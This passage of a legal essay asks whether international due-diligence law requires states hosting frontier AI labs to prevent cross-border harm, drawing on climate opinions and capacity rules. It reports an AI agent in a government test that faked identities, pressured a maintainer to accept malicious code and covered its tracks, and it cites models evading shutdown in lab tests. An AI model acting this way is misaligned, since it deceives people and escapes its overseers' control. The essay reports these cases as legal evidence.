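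The lawyers disagree most sharply about how well a danger must be established. Those who apply the sliding scale to AI can rely on plausible indications of grave harm, because precaution is already part of due diligence. Those who confine the stringent standard to climate law want something closer to the scientific consensus that the Court had before it in 2025. Someone could accept the whole general argument and still conclude that host states owe only ordinary care for now, if the evidence of severe risk is not yet good enough.

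The other disagreement concerns capacity. A lack of it can excuse a state, as it did in Armed Activities. Uganda complained in a counterclaim that Congo had tolerated rebels near the border, but the Court did not accept that Congo's inaction amounted to toleration, because its government had so little control over the remote area where the rebels operated. In 2025, as Voigt emphasises, the Court also held that the requirements of diligence rise as a state's capacity grows. Oyarzábal wants each state's capacity to count, but not so much that the standard becomes entirely relative. The states with leading AI labs are among the richest and most technically able, and they have legal power over those labs. They would therefore have no excuse for falling below the common standard, and if capacity also raises the standard, more would be expected of them than of any other state.

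## How grave and how well established a danger must be

A lawyer applying the sliding scale of care to frontier AI has to show where the danger falls on it. That depends on how likely the harm is, how severe it would be and how good the evidence is. International courts have explained how likelihood and severity affect the standard, but they have said less about the quality of the evidence, which is the main point in dispute for AI.

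### Probability and seriousness

The customary duty to prevent harm applies only where there is a risk of significant harm. In paragraph 275 of its 2025 climate opinion, the International Court of Justice said that whether an activity carries such a risk depends partly on the combined probability and severity of the harm. Judges must also consider the possible long-term effects of present activities. The standard of care a state owes also becomes more demanding with "the probability and the seriousness of possible harm".

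The standard is easy to apply when harm is both likely and grave, as it is for climate change. It is harder to apply when harm is only one of these. An old fuel depot beside a border river may well leak, but the leak would do limited damage. A well-run nuclear power station will probably never hurt anyone abroad, but a meltdown could make part of a neighbouring country uninhabitable. The Court did not say which of the two a government must watch more closely.

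The International Law Commission's 2001 Articles on prevention define risk to include both a high probability of significant cross-border harm and a low probability of disastrous harm. In its commentary, the Commission explained that probability and magnitude together set the threshold, so a small chance of moderate damage would not normally be enough. It associated the low-probability end of the range with ultrahazardous activities.

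Almost the same definition appears in the Institute of International Law's *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Environment of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2025), a resolution dated five weeks after the Court's climate opinion. The Institute is a private association of international lawyers, so its resolutions do not bind states, but courts and governments sometimes cite them. Under Article 1, risk includes "a low probability of disastrous impacts", including long-term impacts. Under Article 3, the standard of diligence varies with several factors, the first of which is the probability and degree of risk.

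The resolution supports an argument about AI only indirectly, because it covers the environment of the high seas, the deep seabed and the atmosphere outside national airspace, and so would not cover a cyberattack on a hospital. Its preamble also refers to "progressive development", a legal term for proposing new law as well as recording existing law. The Institute of International Law took all three climate opinions into account, but it asked for "an adequate level of vigilance" and did not adopt the word "stringent". The resolution does show that a group of senior international lawyers, writing after those opinions, still thought a remote chance of disaster was enough to trigger the duty to prevent.

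Neither the Commission nor the Institute defined "disastrous" or said how small a probability can be before a state may ignore it.

### Plausible indications of risk

When the probability of a harm is unknown, as it often is, the courts rely on the precautionary approach, the rule that lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off measures against serious or irreversible damage. The wording comes from Principle 15 of the non-binding 1992 Rio Declaration. The seabed mining rules made the approach binding on sponsoring states, and in paragraph 131 of the 2011 Seabed opinion the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that precaution is part of a sponsoring state's due diligence even where those rules do not apply. Where the science is insufficient, a state that disregards "plausible indications of potential risks" has not been diligent.

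The Seabed Disputes Chamber found support for this in the *Southern Bluefin Tuna* cases of 1999, which Australia and New Zealand brought against Japan. The Tribunal said in those cases that it could not conclusively assess the parties' scientific evidence about the fish stock, but it still told all three states to act with "prudence and caution" and found that the stock needed urgent conservation measures.

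In 2011 the Chamber saw only a trend towards making precaution part of customary law. In 2025 the International Court of Justice quoted paragraph 131 of the Chamber's opinion in its account of the customary duty to prevent environmental harm. It added that states should not refrain from or delay preventive action because of scientific uncertainty. But it said that precaution guides states "where applicable", and did not explain when it does not apply.

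The Chamber pointed out that precaution has limits. Principle 15 concerns threats of serious or irreversible damage and refers to cost-effective measures. A government need not close an industry because a disaster is conceivable. The word "indications" also suggests that there must be a specific basis for concern, such as a test result, a near miss or a credible account of how the harm would come about. Being unable to rule out a danger should not be enough.

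When there is a plausible indication of danger, Article 5 of the Institute's resolution first requires the state to have the risk assessed before the activity begins. The state does not yet have to do everything it can, but if the harm might be serious or irreversible, it must also take appropriate precautionary measures, share what it knows and consult other states about those measures.

### Whether gravity alone is enough

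When the International Court of Justice called the standard stringent, it was addressing a risk it described as "indisputably established", which is far better proven than a plausible risk. In paragraph 283, the Court said that diligence becomes more demanding for all states where generally recognised scientific evidence shows that significant harm is highly probable. It then referred back to paragraph 138, where it had called the climate standard stringent. The cross-reference suggests that the Court chose the word in large part because a high probability of harm was well proved.

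Many people worry that AI could cause enormous harm. There are some signs that this could happen, but experts disagree about how likely it is. The climate opinions did not have to deal with such a case.

The gravity of a danger is arguably enough to require stringent due diligence. Paragraph 275 does not require scientific consensus, and the Commission's definition of risk would be pointless if an unlikely disaster never called for more than ordinary care. Governments already take extra care against unlikely disasters. They license nuclear reactors, inspect them constantly and can shut them down, although a severe accident at any one reactor is very unlikely.

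The comparison with reactors is of limited help, though, because nobody has failure rates for an AI model more capable than any yet built. Engineers can estimate the low probability of a meltdown, at least roughly, from the failure rates of pumps and valves and from decades of operation. The danger from such a model may be remote or quite likely, and a regulator cannot assume it is remote. A court considering a grave danger of unknown probability would have to combine the 2001 definition, which covers small probabilities, with the precautionary approach, which covers poor evidence. No international court has yet said what standard results.

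The most defensible reading is probably that a grave danger can raise the standard well above the ordinary level without any proof that harm is likely, but that a court would hesitate to call the standard stringent without some finding on probability. In paragraph 254 the Court listed the level of scientific knowledge among the circumstances that affect diligence, along with the risk of harm and its urgency, so judges who ignored the state of the evidence would be leaving out one of the Court's factors.

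The two views differ less in practice than in wording. Both require a state that faces a plausible disaster to investigate and take precautions. They differ when a government has investigated, found the evidence ambiguous and chosen the cheaper of two safeguards. That choice would probably satisfy ordinary diligence if it was reasonable, but it might not satisfy the stringent standard.

### A worked example with invented numbers

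Suppose that a state hosts two plants. The figures are invented. Plant A has a 10 per cent chance each year of an accident that kills 100 people abroad. Plant B has a 0.01 per cent chance each year of an accident that kills 10 million. Multiplying the probability by the number of deaths gives the expected deaths per year:

- Plant A: 0.1 × 100 = 10
- Plant B: 0.0001 × 10,000,000 = 1,000

By this measure plant B is a hundred times as dangerous, and the state should direct most of its effort there.

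Experience would suggest the opposite. Over fifty years, the chance of at least one accident is about 99.5 per cent at plant A and about 0.5 per cent at plant B. An inspector who neglected plant B for a whole career would almost certainly retire without seeing an accident there, and the neighbouring state would have no damage to show a court. Argentina found in Pulp Mills that a claim about poor prevention is hard to win without damage.

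No international court has adopted multiplying probability by harm as its test. In paragraph 275 the Court used the vaguer word "combined", and the judges did not explain why they went no further. The most practical reason not to multiply is that the result depends on a probability nobody can check. If the true probability at plant B were 0.0001 per cent, its expected deaths would fall from 1,000 a year to 10, the same as at plant A. Even after fifty years without an accident, a court could not tell which probability was right.

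Multiplying probability by harm also gives a lot of weight to speculation. A one-in-a-billion yearly chance of killing all eight billion people on Earth comes to eight expected deaths a year, nearly as many as at plant A. A claimant could make almost any activity look dangerous by describing a big enough catastrophe. The International Law Commission wanted to keep the duty of prevention from covering virtually every activity, and this formula would make that difficult.

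The formula may understate the danger in another respect. It counts one accident that kills 10 million people as equal to 100,000 accidents that kill 100 each, although a country might recover from many small accidents spread over centuries but not from the single large one. Courts have stressed irreversible harm, which an average does not distinguish from reversible harm.

Finally, due diligence depends on what a government could reasonably have done, so the available safeguards matter as well as the danger. The International Court of Justice said in paragraph 286 of its climate opinion that states should use readily available technology where it can address a risk. If a cheap valve would halve the chance of an accident at plant A, a state that failed to require it could be in breach, even if plant B were much more dangerous.

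The calculation is still a useful check on a government's reasoning. A ministry that spent nothing on plant B because an accident was unlikely would have failed to consider how serious one would be.

### The evidence in the climate cases

The climate courts had a scientific consensus to rely on. The International Court of Justice treated the IPCC's reports as "comprehensive and authoritative restatements" of the best available science. The General Assembly had already noted the consensus in its resolution requesting the opinion, including the finding that human greenhouse gas emissions are unequivocally the dominant cause of warming since the mid-twentieth century. A state disputing the basic facts would have been contradicting a resolution the Assembly had adopted.

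The Court also found that accumulated emissions are already causing significant harm through effects such as rising seas and extreme weather. The evidence therefore went beyond forecasts, and the probability of some harm was no longer in question.

In a case about AI, a court would have evidence of harm that has already happened, tests of what current models can do, and arguments about models that do not exist yet.

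### The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report

The body that most resembles the IPCC is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly established only in 2025. According to the United Nations, the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 from a list the Secretary-General had recommended. They include two scientists each from the United States and China, the main host states. The panel published its first findings that July in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026).

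The panel warned that the gap between what AI can do and how well people can manage its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It gave no probability for such outcomes, and its evidence varies a good deal from one danger to another.

The panel's account is most concrete on cyberattacks. It reported that in April 2026, unreleased models found many unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers within weeks. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let a remote attacker crash a machine with two malformed packets. The makers of the Firefox browser, who were using such models, fixed 423 security bugs that month, compared with a usual 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Defenders benefited in these cases, but an attacker with the same model could exploit the flaws. Because people in every country run the same software, the harm would easily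 cross borders. The panel also noted that criminals have already used AI to assist in cyberattacks. Some cross-border harm is therefore close to certain, though its likely scale is much less clear.

The panel found that AI is gradually lowering the expertise needed to develop and use biological weapons. The harm could be a pandemic, which would satisfy any definition of "disastrous". But the panel listed biological weapons among the subjects on which it could not yet draw confident conclusions, and wrote that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood.

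Loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' wishes and nobody can reliably stop them, could be the gravest danger, but it has the least direct evidence. The United Nations panel reported that models in laboratory settings have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and that leading models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. It also said that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. These findings show that the problem exists in a minor form, but not how often it would occur in ordinary use or whether it would grow into a catastrophe.

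The evidence is generally strongest for the less extreme harms. A court should not accept an argument that refers only to "AI risk", because it would combine the certainty of minor cyberattacks with the gravity of a pandemic.

Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said in a United Nations press release (2026) that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities increase, whether on its own or through malicious users. The absence of a guarantee is a good reason for precaution, particularly when the panel can also point to deceptive behaviour in tests. But the statement's legal effect is limited, because it is not a finding that catastrophe is "highly probable", the wording used in paragraph 283.

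It is hard to tell how far the panel's members disagree. They affirmed only a "broad" consensus, no member had to endorse every point, and they did not record who dissented from what. On economic questions they set out the competing forecasts in some detail and cited a large survey of economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and skilled forecasters. The median forecast for AI's contribution to American productivity was roughly 1.2 per cent a year by 2030, or 1.9 to 2.0 per cent if AI advances rapidly. Most of the disagreement in the survey was over what AI's effects would be at a given rate of progress.

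The panel cited no comparable figures for catastrophic harm. Even a good survey about such harm would be of limited use in court. It could support a claim that the risk is plausible by showing that informed people take it seriously. But the answers would be opinions about the future, and if they ranged from almost zero to very high, that spread would be evidence that the science was not "generally recognized".

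The other main assessment, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), came out in February 2026. It summarised the evidence on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, with contributions from more than 100 experts. Governments had asked for the series of reports at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, England. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated someone to an advisory panel, but the contributing experts had full discretion over the content.

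A court should be careful about treating the two assessments as independent confirmation of each other. Bengio led one and co-chairs the other, and the United Nations panel cites the February report for several of its main points. One of these is what both call an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers have too little evidence if they act now but may be too late to prevent the harm if they wait for more.

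This dilemma is the best argument against reserving the stringent standard for established dangers. Greenhouse gases accumulated for decades while scientists improved their measurements. If AI capabilities advance much faster than research on their risks, a rule that requires full care only after a consensus has formed might never apply in time. The argument is strong as policy, but in law it supports a more active use of precaution, which the courts have already accepted, more clearly than it supports the word "stringent".

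### The July 2026 test incident

More direct evidence came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models. In July 2026 it set a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network for AI agents, which are models that can carry out tasks over many steps. AISI let the agents use the open internet and switched off the filters that normally block misuse, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. On 28 July its security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

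AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took seventeen of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

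The agent used deception to pursue its task although nobody had told it to, which makes the incident more relevant to loss of control than an ordinary case of misuse would be. If the maintainer had approved the code, users of the project in any country could have installed it, so the effects could have crossed borders. Because AISI is part of the British government, a foreign victim would not have had to argue that Britain had failed to supervise a private company.

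The incident is weak evidence of how probable the danger is. Mythos 5 acted out of bounds in nine of the 43 runs that involved it, or about 21 per cent, but this figure should not be treated as the rate at which the model attacks people. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind, so the runs were not independent. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. AISI also tested the models in a configuration that was not available to the public, and wrote that it could not say how likely such behaviour is in other conditions.

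In its first report, AISI also could not be certain whether the agent had understood that its targets were real, and it described its findings so far as mixed. If the agent thought the exercise was fictional, the incident is weaker evidence of how it would treat people it knew to be real. AISI's October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, examines why Mythos 5 attempted the attack.

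The incident provides little direct evidence of how grave the danger is, because the attacks failed. But AISI observed that several failed narrowly, because a person was alert, and that no technical barrier in those cases would reliably stop a more capable agent.

Its main legal importance is that it limits what governments can now claim not to have foreseen. Before July 2026, a state could have said that an AI agent deceiving strangers to reach its goal was largely theoretical. A government agency has since watched it happen and published the details. That is a plausible indication of risk on almost any reading of paragraph 131, and a host state that disregarded it would struggle to show diligence.

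### Whether AI has an equivalent of the IPCC

No body yet produces assessments of AI that courts could rely on as they relied on the IPCC's in the climate cases. The United Nations panel on AI has the closest mandate, because the General Assembly created it to assess the science regularly and to document consensus and disagreement. However, the Assembly confined it to non-military AI, so it cannot assess some of the uses that other states may fear most. It has also published only a preliminary report, whereas the IPCC has issued assessments since 1990.

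Government approval is another difference. Member governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, which makes it awkward for them to reject the findings later. The United Nations panel's members serve in a personal capacity, and their report states that it does not represent the views of any government or of the United Nations. This protects the scientists from political pressure, but it also lets a host state say in court that it never accepted their conclusions.

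A court could still rely on the panel, since the climate opinions do not make government approval a condition of good science. The Institute's resolution says only that scientific institutions play an indispensable role in determining objectively what counts as harm or a risk of it. But if the parties disputed the panel's findings, the judges would be in much the same position as in Pulp Mills, with two sets of experts and no agreed way to choose between them.

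The position could change fairly soon. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, and the International Court of Justice has said that new scientific knowledge can make the standard of diligence more demanding (para. 284). If the panel found that a particular kind of severe cross-border harm was probable, and other scientists generally agreed, host states would owe more care from then on, even without a new treaty.

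## How a state's capacity changes what it owes

What a state owes under due diligence depends partly on its capacity, meaning the money, expertise, technology and institutions it can use to prevent harm, so two states facing the same danger may owe different amounts of care. In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber held rich and poor states to nearly the same duties, but under the climate opinions of 2024 and 2025, states that can do more owe more. Which approach a court took to AI would matter little for the United States, which is rich, but could matter a great deal for a small country where a foreign lab has built a data centre.

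### Equal duties for states that sponsor mining

Nauru, whose worries about liability led to the 2011 opinion, had very little capacity to supervise the company it sponsored. Poisel's *Deep Seabed Mining* puts the country's land area at around 21 square kilometres, its population at about 10,000 and its private-sector workforce at fewer than 300. The income per head that Poisel cites implies an economy of about $55 million a year. The company wanted to explore 74,830 square kilometres of ocean floor.

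Nauru argued that if sponsors faced large liabilities, developing states might be unable to take part in seabed mining, although the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea was meant to help them do so. Article 148 of the Convention gives this argument some support, because it promotes the participation of developing states with "due regard to their special interests and needs".

The same article, however, says that this is to happen "as specifically provided for" in the Convention's part on the seabed. The Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, found several specific provisions, such as those that reserve mining sites for developing states and promote training and the transfer of technology. But the general provisions on a sponsor's responsibilities and liability make no allowance for developing states, so the Chamber concluded in paragraph 158 that these provisions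 apply equally to every sponsoring state.

In paragraph 159, the Chamber added a policy reason. If poorer states owed less, companies from rich countries could set up subsidiaries there, obtain sponsorship and face lighter controls. The Chamber warned against sponsoring states "of convenience", which echoes the "flags of convenience" under which shipowners register vessels in countries with undemanding rules.

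The Chamber had some reason to worry. When Nauru and Tonga applied to the International Seabed Authority in 2008, the companies they sponsored were both local subsidiaries of Nautilus Minerals, a foreign company whose shares traded in Toronto and London. Two Nauruan foundations later took over the Nauruan company, but Poisel notes that a former Nautilus chief executive sat on its board. The arrangement had the corporate structure that the Chamber described, though it may have had nothing to do with lax rules, since the site Nauru's company wanted lay in an area reserved for the Authority and developing states.

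The Chamber did allow for some differences. The mining rules require precaution in the terms of the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which states act "according to their capabilities", so a developed state may have to take stricter precautions. The duty to follow best environmental practices has no such qualification. In paragraph 162 the Chamber called "capabilities" a broad and imprecise reference to the differences between developed and developing states, and said the standard depends on the scientific knowledge and technical capability a state has in the relevant field. On that test, a middle-income country with a good oceanographic institute might owe more precaution than a richer one without any marine scientists.

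Poisel welcomes the opinion for setting the highest standards for all sponsors, whatever their finances. The main objection is that the same duties can burden some states far more than others. Germany could probably staff a seabed inspectorate from agencies it already has, whereas Nauru would have to build one from almost nothing. Principle 11 of the Rio Declaration similarly states that some countries' environmental standards may impose an "unwarranted economic and social cost" on others. The Chamber answered that developing states should receive the assistance they need, including training. It did not say what a sponsor owes if nobody provides that assistance.

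### Greater duties for more capable states

Climate law starts from a different principle, common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities. Under it, a state's share of the effort depends on how much it has contributed to the problem and on what it can do now. Past contributions matter because the wealthiest countries industrialised first. The International Court of Justice cited the IPCC's finding that about 58 per cent of carbon emissions from the start of industrialisation to 2019 came before 1990. The Court said the principle creates no new obligations but guides the interpretation of treaties and customary rules on the environment.

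In its 2024 opinion, ITLOS found that Article 194(1) provides a basis for states' obligations to differ according to their capabilities, which it took to include scientific, technical, economic and financial ones. States with greater means must therefore do more to cut emissions.

Article 194(2), on pollution that crosses borders, does not mention capabilities. The Tribunal acknowledged that this omission could mean that all states owe the same measures, and that the cross-border setting gave this reading some support. It still held in paragraph 249 that the measures may differ, because the obligation is one of due diligence, and what due diligence requires depends partly on a state's capabilities. In 2011 the Chamber had treated a similar omission as a reason for equal treatment.

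The International Court of Justice extended the idea to customary law. It reasoned in paragraph 290 that a duty to use "all the means at its disposal" must depend on what means a state has. In support, it quoted paragraph 17 of the International Law Commission's commentary to Article 3 of the 2001 Articles on prevention. The Commission starts from the care "expected of a good Government", which has a legal system and enough resources to control and monitor dangerous activities. It expects more from a state with a well-developed economy and highly evolved institutions, but it expects any government to be vigilant and to monitor hazardous activities on its territory.

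The ITLOS and ICJ climate opinions differ slightly on how a state's capacity affects what it owes. For ITLOS, the standard is stringent for every state, but its implementation depends on the state's resources. The ICJ went further in paragraph 292, where it said that developed states must satisfy "a more demanding standard of conduct". A poor state that did little would probably have to show under the ITLOS wording that it lacked the means to do more, while under the ICJ wording it could argue that it had owed less from the start.

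The Court also refused to sort states into two fixed groups. The standard depends on each country's circumstances and rises as the country develops. For example, a government that wrote its factory safety rules when the country was poor cannot rely on them indefinitely after decades of growth.

Both courts said that limited means cannot justify undue delay or a general exemption. The Commission had likewise said in 2001 that a state's economic level is a factor in judging its diligence but cannot release it from the obligation.

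Paragraph 283 of the Court's opinion seems more lenient. Under it, a state that lacks the capacity to obtain scientific information and act on it properly may not be in breach if it fails to take preventive measures. This is consistent with the limit if lack of capacity excuses a state from particular measures but not from the whole duty. A government without climate modellers might be excused for misjudging how its forests will respond to warming, but it would be hard to excuse having no emissions policy.

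Critics of differentiation include Oyarzábal of the International Law Commission, who warned against making the standard entirely relative. Victims of a spill suffer the same harm whether the state upstream is rich or poor. A lower duty might also reward neglect, because a government that never trained inspectors could later use the lack of them as an excuse. The Commission's 2001 commentary partly meets this last objection, because it treats building capacity as part of the duty. The Commission said that effective prevention may require a state to provide enough money and trained staff to manage and monitor the activity.

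### A common minimum

The two approaches conflict less than they appear to. The Chamber was interpreting a part of the Convention that takes developing states' needs into account only where it says so, and that restriction did not bind the climate courts.

States can also choose whether to sponsor a mining company, whereas every country emits greenhouse gases and a poor one cannot simply stop. Neither climate court mentioned this difference. A government that cannot supervise a mining company can decline to sponsor it, so it is fairer to hold that government to the full duty once it has agreed.

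The approaches can be combined by setting a common minimum for every state and higher duties for more capable ones. Paragraph 17 of the commentary already combines them this way, as does the law on pollution from ships. Under Article 211(2) of the Convention, the laws of the state where a ship is registered must have at least the same effect as generally accepted international rules. ITLOS described this as a "minimum threshold", which any state may exceed.

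Lawyers could still disagree about how high the minimum should be. The Chamber set it so high that little could vary with a state's capacity, while the climate courts left much more room. The Chamber's approach seems better for a dangerous activity that a state is free to refuse. Otherwise, people in other countries would bear the risk when a government admits an industry it cannot control. The drawback, which Nauru identified, is that poorer states may have to turn away profitable businesses. Technical assistance would be a better remedy than weak supervision, but other states would have to be willing to provide it.

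### Rich host states and expertise inside the labs

The United States and the United Kingdom could not plead a lack of means under either approach. China would have a weak argument if it relied on its long-standing status as a developing country in climate negotiations, because the Court looks at national circumstances as well as the label, and the Chamber looked at capability in the relevant field. Chinese companies build some of the world's most capable models, so China has much of the relevant expertise within its borders.

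However, much of that expertise belongs to the labs. A ministry may know far less about a new model than the company that trained it, and the company's knowledge may not count as one of the means "at the disposal" of the state.

A lab's knowledge probably counts toward its host state's capacity, at least so far as the government can obtain it. A state can pass a law that requires a lab to disclose its test results, and it can hire people who have worked there. The International Court of Justice requires states to "actively pursue" the scientific information they need to assess a risk, which would presumably include results that a government could demand from a lab. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 commentary, the company should pay for prevention so far as it is responsible for the operation, and the state should pay for its own administration and monitoring. A host state could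 therefore leave much of the testing to a lab, but it would need enough experts of its own to judge whether the results were credible.

The American government's main body for this work is small and unsettled. At the start of 2026 it was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department. In June, a House of Representatives committee advanced a bill to give the centre a statutory basis and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). A month later its director resigned after three months in the post (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026), and the head of the government's standards institute took over temporarily.

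By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) called it "tiny" and reported that it still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence.

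International law lets each state choose which office supervises a dangerous industry, so reporting to the White House would matter only if it made the supervision less effective. A small centre is not in itself a breach, since other federal agencies may have relevant expertise, but the United States could not use the centre's size as an excuse. A court would ask what a country with its resources could have built, because a very rich state that keeps a tiny office for a grave danger does so by choice. The commentary's test is whether the state has "sufficient resources to maintain an adequate administrative apparatus", and what is adequate depends on the hazard.

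In October 2026 the British government announced an additional £120 million for its AI Security Institute and £100 million for a new laboratory on AI and biological threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presents the wider package, which includes this money, as a way to help AI companies grow and to protect the country from threats. Security programmes account for £415 million of the £621 million in itemised spending, about two thirds, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026).

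OpenAI and Anthropic will also provide up to £200 million in resources for the biological laboratory, EconoTimes reports. That is up to twice what the government is investing in the laboratory, and more than the additional money for the institute. It shows how much the two companies can spare for a project outside their main business.

The labs' contribution could help Britain meet its duty by giving it means it would otherwise lack, but it also makes Britain partly dependent on companies whose models it has to test. If a lab could withdraw its support after an unwelcome finding, Britain would have less capacity than the headline figure implies. A careful government would make sure it could continue essential testing without the labs' help.

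### A small state with large data centres

Suppose a country of two million people lets a foreign lab build a very large data centre. The lab trains its most capable models there and runs them for customers around the world. The country has an energy regulator and a data protection office, but nobody in its government can evaluate a frontier model. The country is a host state because it has jurisdiction over the building and the local company that operates it.

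The Chamber's argument about convenience fits this case fairly well. If a small state owed less because it had no experts, a lab could move its riskiest training there and leave stricter supervision behind. Even if the lab moved for cheap electricity rather than weak rules, the people exposed to the danger would be no safer.

The comparison is also weaker because a lab needs only ordinary permits, so the small state, unlike a mining sponsor, has made no formal promise to supervise it. If the company moves its computers to another state but keeps its headquarters, managers and researchers in the United States, the United States can still regulate what they do abroad, and its duty does not shrink because that state has one too. The risk of a state "of convenience" is greatest if the home state's rules cover only models trained on its territory, or if the lab moves its management as well.

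The small state could not fairly be expected to match Britain's testing, but it could still meet a common minimum without a large staff of computer scientists. Before it issues a permit, it can find out what the lab intends to train and who will check the models for dangerous abilities. It can make the permit conditional on tests by a competent body elsewhere, and it can keep the legal power and the practical means to cut the electricity.

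The small state would need help with the rest. Under Article 4 of the 2001 Articles, states are to cooperate and, "as necessary", seek assistance from competent international organisations. Nauru could turn to the International Seabed Authority, but AI has no equivalent body, so the small state would have to ask the lab's home government or another country with a testing institute. A member of the European Union could also ask the European Commission's AI Office. If no one would help, the legally safest course would be to refuse the most dangerous training and allow the data centre to do ordinary work.

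Some small, rich countries want large data centres but may have few AI experts today. On a narrow reading of the Chamber's paragraph 162, they would owe less precaution for that reason. But a government that can afford to attract a frontier lab can usually afford to hire people to supervise it. Under the Court's approach, that money is among the means at its disposal, so a lack of experts would excuse it only for as long as it reasonably needed to recruit them.

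## What stringent diligence would require of a state that hosts frontier AI labs

This section assumes, for the sake of argument, that the duty to prevent covers serious cross-border harm from frontier AI and that the stringent standard applies to it, though lawyers dispute both points. On those assumptions, a host state would find the most useful guidance in paragraphs 280 to 300 of the 2025 climate opinion, where the International Court of Justice set out the elements of diligent conduct.

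The Court wrote that list for climate change, and no court has ruled on AI, so applying any of it to AI labs requires inference. Some of these inferences are much safer than others. The Court also did not separate what ordinary diligence requires from what the stringent standard adds, so most of the additions depend on paragraph 138, which refers to a "heightened degree of vigilance and prevention".

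### Laws that match the danger

Paragraph 281 requires "a national system, including legislation, administrative procedures and an enforcement mechanism". For a host state, ordinary diligence would mean a law that covers its labs, an office to administer it, and penalties for breaking it. This is the safest inference on the list, because the courts had already required much the same for pulp mills and mining companies.

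The stringent standard would probably also require the law to address the gravest dangers. In paragraph 282 the Court said that rules on emissions should be "designed to achieve" the deep and rapid cuts that prevention requires. A state could have many AI laws and still fail an equivalent test. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, found that existing rules dealt with separate problems such as privacy, consumer safety and discrimination, but not with the possibility that AI could cause human extinction. A law aimed at the worst outcomes would need to let officials stop a training run or a release, because a fine imposed after a catastrophe would come too late to prevent it. But governments have not agreed on a target for AI that such a law could be designed to achieve, so a court would find it harder to say that a given law falls short.

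Druzin and colleagues derive a duty to regulate from precaution, which they argue is a general principle of international law. Combined with the right to life, they say, it obliges states to act on the threat of extinction even though nobody knows how probable it is. If they are right, a host state must regulate whether or not the stringent standard ever applies to AI. They acknowledge that the exact legal content of precaution is still debated.

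Stringent diligence would also cover a government's own support for the industry. According to Voigt's article for Verfassungsblog, the Court treated fossil fuel subsidies and exploration licences as matters that appropriate measures must address, and the Inter-American Court said states should make public finance for polluting activities conditional on compliance with climate rules. By analogy, a host state that gave a lab cheap land or large government contracts would be expected to attach safety conditions to them. This inference is weaker, since part of its support comes from a human rights court's opinion on climate policy.

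### Vigilance over private companies

Under ordinary diligence, a host state could rely mainly on what the labs report, as long as officials read the reports, asked questions and investigated when something looked wrong. That would fit the "certain level of vigilance" the Court required in Pulp Mills.

For the most dangerous models, heightened vigilance would probably rule out relying on companies' own accounts of their safeguards. Officials, or independent testers working for them, would have to examine the models to find out whether the safeguards work. In paragraph 282 the Court called for "effective enforcement and monitoring mechanisms" over private operators, and a regulator can hardly monitor effectively if it sees only what a company chooses to show it.

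The checks would also have to continue after release. ITLOS held in 2024 that states must keep the effects of activities they have permitted under "continuing surveillance". That obligation comes from Article 204 of the law of the sea convention and does not apply to AI, but the reason for it does, because people find uses for a model that its testers did not anticipate. If anyone can download a model, neither the lab nor the state can recall the copies once they have spread, so the state would have to do most of its checking before release.

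The state would answer for its own failure to supervise the labs, but none of this would require officials to run them. Verfassungsblog quotes the Court's example from paragraph 428, in which a state may be responsible for taking no regulatory or legislative measures to limit private companies' emissions.

### Looking for evidence

The duty in paragraph 283 to "actively pursue" scientific information seems to apply at any level of diligence. A host state exercising ordinary diligence would follow the published research, read the labs' test results and ask for what was missing. Under the stringent standard, it would probably also run its own tests, get access to unpublished results and fund research on questions the labs have little reason to study. The Court did not list these steps, but they follow from its stated purpose for seeking the information, which is to assess how probable and serious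 the harm is. Published work on frontier AI does not yet allow anyone to make that assessment. Better evidence can also raise the standard of care, but a government would gain nothing by avoiding that evidence if failing to investigate is itself a breach.

It is less clear what the state should do with its findings. ITLOS held that states must publish the results of their monitoring of marine pollution or pass them to competent international organisations. Publication would suit most findings about AI, but a full account of how a model helped design a pathogen could help someone make one. A host state could more sensibly share such findings with other governments in confidence. The International Court of Justice gave this some support in paragraph 285, where it said that states need to cooperate and share technical knowledge, partly so that their protective measures do not create new cross-border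 risks.

### Safeguards that already exist

Under paragraph 286, states are expected to use readily available technology that can address a risk. An ordinarily diligent host state would therefore require the safeguards that comparable labs already use, such as filters against misuse, protection against theft of the model and a reliable way to shut it down.

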